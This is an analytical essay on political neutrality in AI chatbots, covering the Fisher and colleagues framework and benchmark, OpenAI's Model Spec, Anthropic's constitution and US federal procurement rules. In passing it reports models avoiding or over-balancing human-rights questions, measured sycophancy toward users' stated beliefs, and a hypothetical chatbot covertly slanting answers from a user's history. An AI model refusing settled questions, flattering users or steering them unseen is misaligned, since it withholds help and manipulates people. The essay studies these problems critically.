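- **Neutrality of procedure** means following rules that people on every side can accept, such as treating similar cases alike and giving each side an equal chance to state its case.
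- **Neutrality of effect** means not in fact making people more likely to adopt any option or viewpoint.

Rawls thought a just state could have neutral aims, but that neutral effects were impracticable because any set of laws helps some ways of life attract followers and leaves others to decline. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) apply his ideas to AI developers. They quote his description of a state that does nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine". A comprehensive doctrine, for Rawls, is a person's overall view of life and of right and wrong.

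A design can have a neutral aim and a neutral procedure without having neutral effects. Suppose a town's election office runs a chatbot that describes the two candidates for mayor. The staff have no preference about who wins. They give each candidate 100 words under the same headings, show the candidates in random order and check every claim in the same way. But everyone in town already knows the current mayor, and few people have heard of her challenger, so most of what voters learn from the chatbot is about the challenger. Before using it, 60 of every 100 voters support the mayor, 20 support the challenger and 20 are undecided. Afterwards, 50 support the mayor and 45 support the challenger.

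The office could try to restore the mayor's lead by giving her more space, but then its procedure would no longer be neutral. It could also shut the chatbot down, which would preserve the advantage she gets from being better known. Fisher and colleagues similarly argue that, in politics generally, doing nothing implicitly favours the stronger side. Whether the chatbot or its absence counts as neutral depends on the baseline, which makes neutrality of effect hard to define.

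Real chatbots can have such effects too. In the experiment with partisan chatbots, even the control version moved people's views on some policies in a liberal direction.

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that people can depart from neutrality "to a greater or lesser extent". An election chatbot that gave the mayor 110 words and the challenger 90 would be less neutral than one that gave them 100 each, but far more neutral than one that left the challenger out. Such comparisons are easy when two designs differ in only one respect, but it is harder to say whether equal space with loaded language is more neutral than unequal space with fair language.

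Fisher and colleagues argue that complete political neutrality is impossible for several reasons. A commitment to neutrality favours values such as tolerance and civility, and a position halfway between left and right is still a political position. A model's output also reflects the views in its training text and those of the people who rate its replies. Because models generate text partly at random, a model that is balanced on average may still sometimes give a slanted answer.

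A company can still sincerely try not to favour a party, but outsiders cannot see whether its aims are neutral, as Fisher and colleagues acknowledge. Procedures are easier to check, since anyone can count the words each candidate gets.

### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues think complete neutrality is out of reach, so they propose eight ways to approximate it. Four concern a single reply, three concern a whole system, and one concerns all the systems people use. They rate each on five qualities: utility (whether it helps the user), safety, clarity, fairness to all viewpoints, and user agency (whether users control what information they get). The last column of the table lists the qualities they judge each one to lack.

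| Approximation | How it works | Formal definition | Lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | $M(x) = \emptyset$ | Utility, user agency |
| Avoidance | The model gives related information but no answer | $\text{dist}(M(x), \{y^{*}\}) > k$ | Clarity, user agency |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents every reasonable view | $M(x) = \{y_1, \dots, y_m\}$ | Safety, clarity |
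| Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels its slant | $M(x) = \{y_i, b(i)\}$ | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | The model treats different users, or similar topics, alike | $M(x \mid K) \approx M(x \mid L)$ | User agency |
| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a model that shares their slant | For every user $U_j$, use $M_j$ | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | The developer describes the whole system's slant | $M_i, B(i)$ | Safety, fairness |
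| Neutrality through diversity | People can choose among systems with different slants | $\text{Var}(\{M_i(x)\}_{i=1}^{n}) > k$ | Safety, clarity |

$M(x)$ is the reply of model $M$ to the message $x$, and $y^{*}$ is a direct answer. dist measures how far apart two texts are in meaning, and Var measures the variety among the replies of $n$ systems. $K$ and $L$ are two sets of background information about the user or the topic. $b(i)$ and $B(i)$ are descriptions of slant $i$ for users, and $k$ is a threshold that somebody has to choose.

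According to these ratings, no approximation combines user agency with safety. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but the two goals do conflict, because a user who can get any view on request can also get a harmful one.

The formal definitions are easier to satisfy than the ideas behind them. A soup recipe would satisfy the definition of avoidance as a reply to a question about school funding, because it is far enough from a direct answer. A reply could meet the definition of reasonable pluralism by giving one view three paragraphs and every other view a single line. Ten chatbots that express very different political views could satisfy the definition of diversity even if 95% of the public used the same one, because the definition does not take into account how many people use each system.

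Under uniform neutrality, a conservative and a liberal who ask the same question get much the same answer, while under reflective neutrality each gets an answer that suits their politics. Fisher and colleagues named reflective neutrality after a technique in which therapists repeat a patient's thought back without judging it. A therapist can repeat "you feel your sister betrayed you" without agreeing that she did, but a chatbot that adopts the user's slant is agreeing with the user. In practice, this makes reflective neutrality hard to tell apart from sycophancy.

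A developer can also build a slanted system whose individual replies look neutral. If a chatbot refuses to criticise one party's leader but readily criticises the other's, a user who sees only the refusal may think the chatbot is being careful. Testers can detect this kind of slant only by comparing many replies.

Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" to make a system's slant visible. The label would break the slant down into parts, such as views on economic and social questions, and list its possible sources, such as the training data. They recognise that someone would have to choose the measures, and that a ruling party could abuse this power by requiring a score for how much each model supports the country's leader.

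### "Should I quit my job?"

The approximations for single replies were designed for politics but also apply to personal advice. Suppose a hotel receptionist asks a chatbot "Should I quit my job?" and adds only that he dreads going to work.

If the chatbot refuses to answer, he learns nothing about his options, but he may gather that the question is too serious or too personal for a machine. If he gives up at this point, he stays in his job by default, because quitting requires a letter and a conversation with his manager. An adviser's silence can also affect how people treat its later advice.

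The chatbot could avoid the question by replying that many contracts require a month's notice. This is a fact and not a recommendation, but it treats leaving as a practical matter and may encourage him to start planning. Replying that finding a new job can take several months would be just as factual and would probably discourage him. Fisher and colleagues give a political example of the same problem. If someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools, answering that the current share is 30% may seem to endorse that share.

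In a pluralist reply, an adviser might say that some people would leave at once to protect their health, some would wait for another offer, and others would first ask the manager to fix the problem. The receptionist might reasonably conclude that these are the main options and that they are about equally good, but both conclusions may be wrong. He could be entitled to sick leave, which the reply omits. And if he dreads work because his manager threatens him, talking to the manager should not be presented as equal to the other options.

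With output transparency, the chatbot would take a side and label its slant: "Yes, quit. This advice puts wellbeing ahead of income, so give it less weight if you have no savings." He would get a verdict and a way to correct for its slant. But the label can cover only slants that the model or its developer has detected, and admitting bias might make the advice seem more honest and therefore more persuasive. Labels may also do little to protect users, since people who noticed the bias in the experiment with partisan chatbots were influenced about as much as those who did not.

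The labelled verdict would give the receptionist the most to reason with, if he compares it with his own savings and priorities. But all four replies have a more basic weakness, because nobody could advise him well without knowing why he dreads work.

### False balance

A reply that presents several views can mislead if the views are not equally credible. Suppose a parent asks whether the measles vaccine causes autism, and the chatbot gives one paragraph to each side. The parent would naturally infer that experts are divided, although large studies have found no link. Fisher and colleagues call this false balance "both-sidesism".

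A procedure can be neutral by applying the same standard of evidence to each side. A claim with poor evidence will then get a worse report, just as a referee who applies the same rules to both teams may penalize one more often. False balance can also look procedurally neutral, because it gives each side the same space however strong its evidence.

On moral and political questions, the developer has to decide which disagreements are reasonable, and Rawls deliberately left that word vague. Fisher and colleagues offer a flowchart for this. A question such as "Should we have slavery?" prompts little debate, so the model should answer it directly. Gun control has a few common positions, so the model should present them. "Who is the best president?" has too many possible answers for a balanced overview, so the model should avoid answering. People can inspect the flowchart, which is an advantage,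 but someone still had to judge how much debate each question prompts.

They then tested ten models against the flowchart, using questions about voting, human rights, political opinions, conspiracy theories and harmful requests. GPT-4o sorted the replies by type, and two human annotators checked a small sample, with 75% agreement. The table shows how often four of the models gave the type of reply the researchers considered right.

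| Questions | Desired reply | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to vote (44 questions) | Direct answer | 88.6% | 93.2% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Human rights (48 statements) | Direct answer | 64.6% | 8.3% | 64.6% | 20.8% |
| Political opinions (150 questions) | Several views | 99.3% | 98.0% | 92.0% | 69.1% |
| Harmful requests (30 questions) | Refusal | 100% | 93.3% | 70.0% | 16.7% |

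The results for human rights suggest that some models tried to be balanced too often. The researchers based these questions on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views in 68.8% of cases and avoided the question in another 16.7%. Whether that was a mistake depends on the right in question. The Declaration bans slavery, but it also includes a right to paid holidays, and people who all reject slavery may reasonably disagree about whether paid holidays are a universal right.

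The test also detects the form of a reply better than its fairness. A reply that presents three views counts as pluralist even if it mocks one of them. GPT-4o judged its own replies as well as those of its competitors. Newer models have since replaced all four in the table.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out the company's rules for how its models should behave. In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), approaching questions objectively remains one of the stronger defaults. Users and developers can explicitly ask a model to take a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one based on a guess about what they would like to hear.

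These rules are mainly about neutrality of aim and procedure. OpenAI said that in an earlier edition it had asked models to avoid "steering users with an agenda", which concerns aims. The rule that models should treat questions objectively, whatever the user seems to believe, is about procedure. Neither rule requires an answer to leave the user's opinions unchanged.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the examples in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) are still a useful guide to what the company means by objectivity. Under that version, models should give balanced responses to contested questions by default, but they should also argue for almost any position on request, such as limiting city buildings to three storeys. They should avoid "false neutrality" when there is no reasonable disagreement,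 so a model asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports should say yes.

OpenAI also rejects refusal to discuss a polarising topic as a way to stay neutral. It calls such a refusal "a form of agenda" because refusing implicitly endorses the status quo. If a user insists that the model pick a side, the model should make clear that its answer does not necessarily reflect OpenAI's view. In the company's example, the model tosses an imaginary coin.

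Some of the examples show that whether a reply seems neutral depends heavily on which questions are treated as contested. When a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, OpenAI approves of a warm "absolutely" and disapproves of a reply that dwells on the nation's failings and on marginalised communities. The user wanted reassurance, and an unrequested lecture would be tiresome, but a reader who considers the holiday contentious could object that the approved reply takes a side.

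The 2026 edition has more on users' independence. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines their agency "by substituting its own judgment". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it and help them reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

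This leaves the decision with the user, but the model still selects what the user reflects on. A reminder about regret favours not sending the email, while a reminder that the user has ignored the same insult three times favours sending it. Mowshowitz complains more generally that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give models and readers little help with difficult cases.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

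In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that sets out its rules for its model Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. On contested political questions, though, the two companies ask for similar behaviour. Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information in neutral language and, like many professionals who serve the public, generally not to volunteer its opinions. It also wants Claude to state the evidence plainly where it is clear.

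Anthropic also asks Claude to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. One of its reasons is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. This concern is about effects as well as aims, and resembles Fileva's worry about communities whose members all defer to one source. But Anthropic is not promising that Claude's effects will be neutral, because balanced information can change people's minds too.

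### US federal guidance

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets out the US government's rules for the AI systems that federal agencies buy. It followed an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert lists the memorandum as in force since March 2026 and due to lapse in December 2027.

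The memorandum has two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* explains that truth-seeking requires accurate answers that are based on evidence and clearly acknowledge uncertainty where information is incomplete or contradictory. Under ideological neutrality, developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs. The blog post *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* quotes the exception, which allows such judgements if they are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

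The word "intentionally" limits this rule to slant that developers mean to introduce. A developer whose model picked up a slant from its training data would not break it, although the model's answers might still fail the test of truth-seeking. The exception is a form of transparency, since it permits a slant that users ask for or can easily find out about. The two principles concern accuracy and slant, and neither directly addresses whether users think for themselves.

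It is unclear how far the exception extends. Suppose a user's past conversations show that she cares about transgender rights, and she asks whether the law should restrict gender-affirming care for minors. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* describes how a chatbot could use that history to present the best case against restriction without telling her. Her history might count as prompting the slant, even though she would not know about it. OpenAI's rule is clearer here, because she never explicitly asked for a perspective.

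The federal rule is stricter than OpenAI's rules about developers' instructions. In an example from the 2025 edition of OpenAI's rules, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. A user then asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, and the approved answer begins "No". OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. A vendor that built the same slant into a system for a federal agency would have to make that slant readily accessible to users.

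### Whether models follow the rules

A published rule is evidence of what a developer is aiming for, but its models may behave differently. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the 2026 Spec and says it is testing new training methods to teach them the Spec's values.

*SpecEval* (2025) describes a way to check models against such documents. A program generates prompts that target a particular rule, and a language model judges the replies. In one example, GPT-4.1 broke a rule about being "rationally optimistic" by giving a user unrealistic guarantees, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered balanced encouragement. One example cannot show how common violations are, and the language model used as a judge may share the faults of the models it judges.

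Evidence about whether models agree with users bears more directly on neutrality. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI told models not to change their stance solely to agree with the user. But Dubois and colleagues tested three models in 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5, and found that replies were on average more sycophantic when users stated a belief than when they asked a question. The study did not measure exactly what the rule forbids, since a model can flatter a user without changing its stance. Still, the result suggests that a developer can write a rule against sycophancy well before its models reliably follow it.

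The US government relies largely on vendors for such evidence. The memorandum directs companies that want federal contracts to measure and disclose political bias in their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model’s political bias*. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A company that designs its own test can choose questions on which its model does well, and the results for human rights and political opinions show how much that choice matters.

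### Letting users choose the style of advice

Developers could also let users decide how a chatbot advises them. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, whose author discloses consulting income from Meta and the investment firm a16z crypto, makes this case for political questions. It favours explicit choice over unannounced personalisation because people know about a slant they have chosen and can compare it with others. People asking political questions may be ambivalent, angry or just testing the chatbot, so a model that guesses what they want is likely to drift towards agreeing with them.

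The author built a simple web application to show how this could work. A user asks a political question and first gets a "neutral" answer from Google's Gemini model, which follows instructions drawn from several companies' guidance on political topics. The user can then pick an ideological perspective from a menu and read a second answer. The author also suggests showing answers from different perspectives side by side, or having users choose a perspective before the conversation starts. Side-by-side answers expose people to more views but take longer to read. Choosing in advance is cumbersome because most conversations are not about politics.

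Someone still has to decide which perspectives the menu offers. The application's choices included "Libertarian" and "MAGA", and one reader asked why there was no Green or Social Democrat. Companies could ask political groups to write their own entries, but would then have to choose the groups. A marketplace open to anyone would avoid that choice, but companies would have to rank the entries, and people may favour whatever comes first. Users also read the "neutral" answer first, so its framing may affect how they judge the others.

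The same problem would arise with a menu of advice styles. Suppose a chatbot offers "direct", "balanced", "questions only" and "supportive". A user can get a verdict when she is in a hurry and questions when she has time. But the menu has no option for hearing the strongest case against her plan, and she may not think to ask for it.

Users may also choose agreement. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* cites research in which people preferred chatbots that shared their politics, even though those chatbots left them less informed. In the author's research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, Democrats preferred answers that leaned left to ones that leaned right, and Republicans the reverse, but both groups liked neutral answers best. The author suggests that people may want neutrality when they think about it and agreement when they are talking to a chatbot. If so, what users choose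 may depend on when they choose it. The same person might ask to be challenged when calm and switch to "supportive" straight after a quarrel.

In 2026, OpenAI retired most of its detailed guidance on style so that its models' style could adapt to what users like, but a model may adopt a perspective only on explicit request. Style can also affect what users believe, however. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, a more conversational style made false health claims more credible, so a chatbot that adapts its style to a user's taste may also become more persuasive to that user.

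Users might be as likely to keep a chatbot's default advice style as workers are to stay in a pension plan that enrols them automatically. A developer that makes "supportive" the default and offers "balanced" in a settings menu gives users a choice, but it still decides how the chatbot will treat everyone who never changes the setting.
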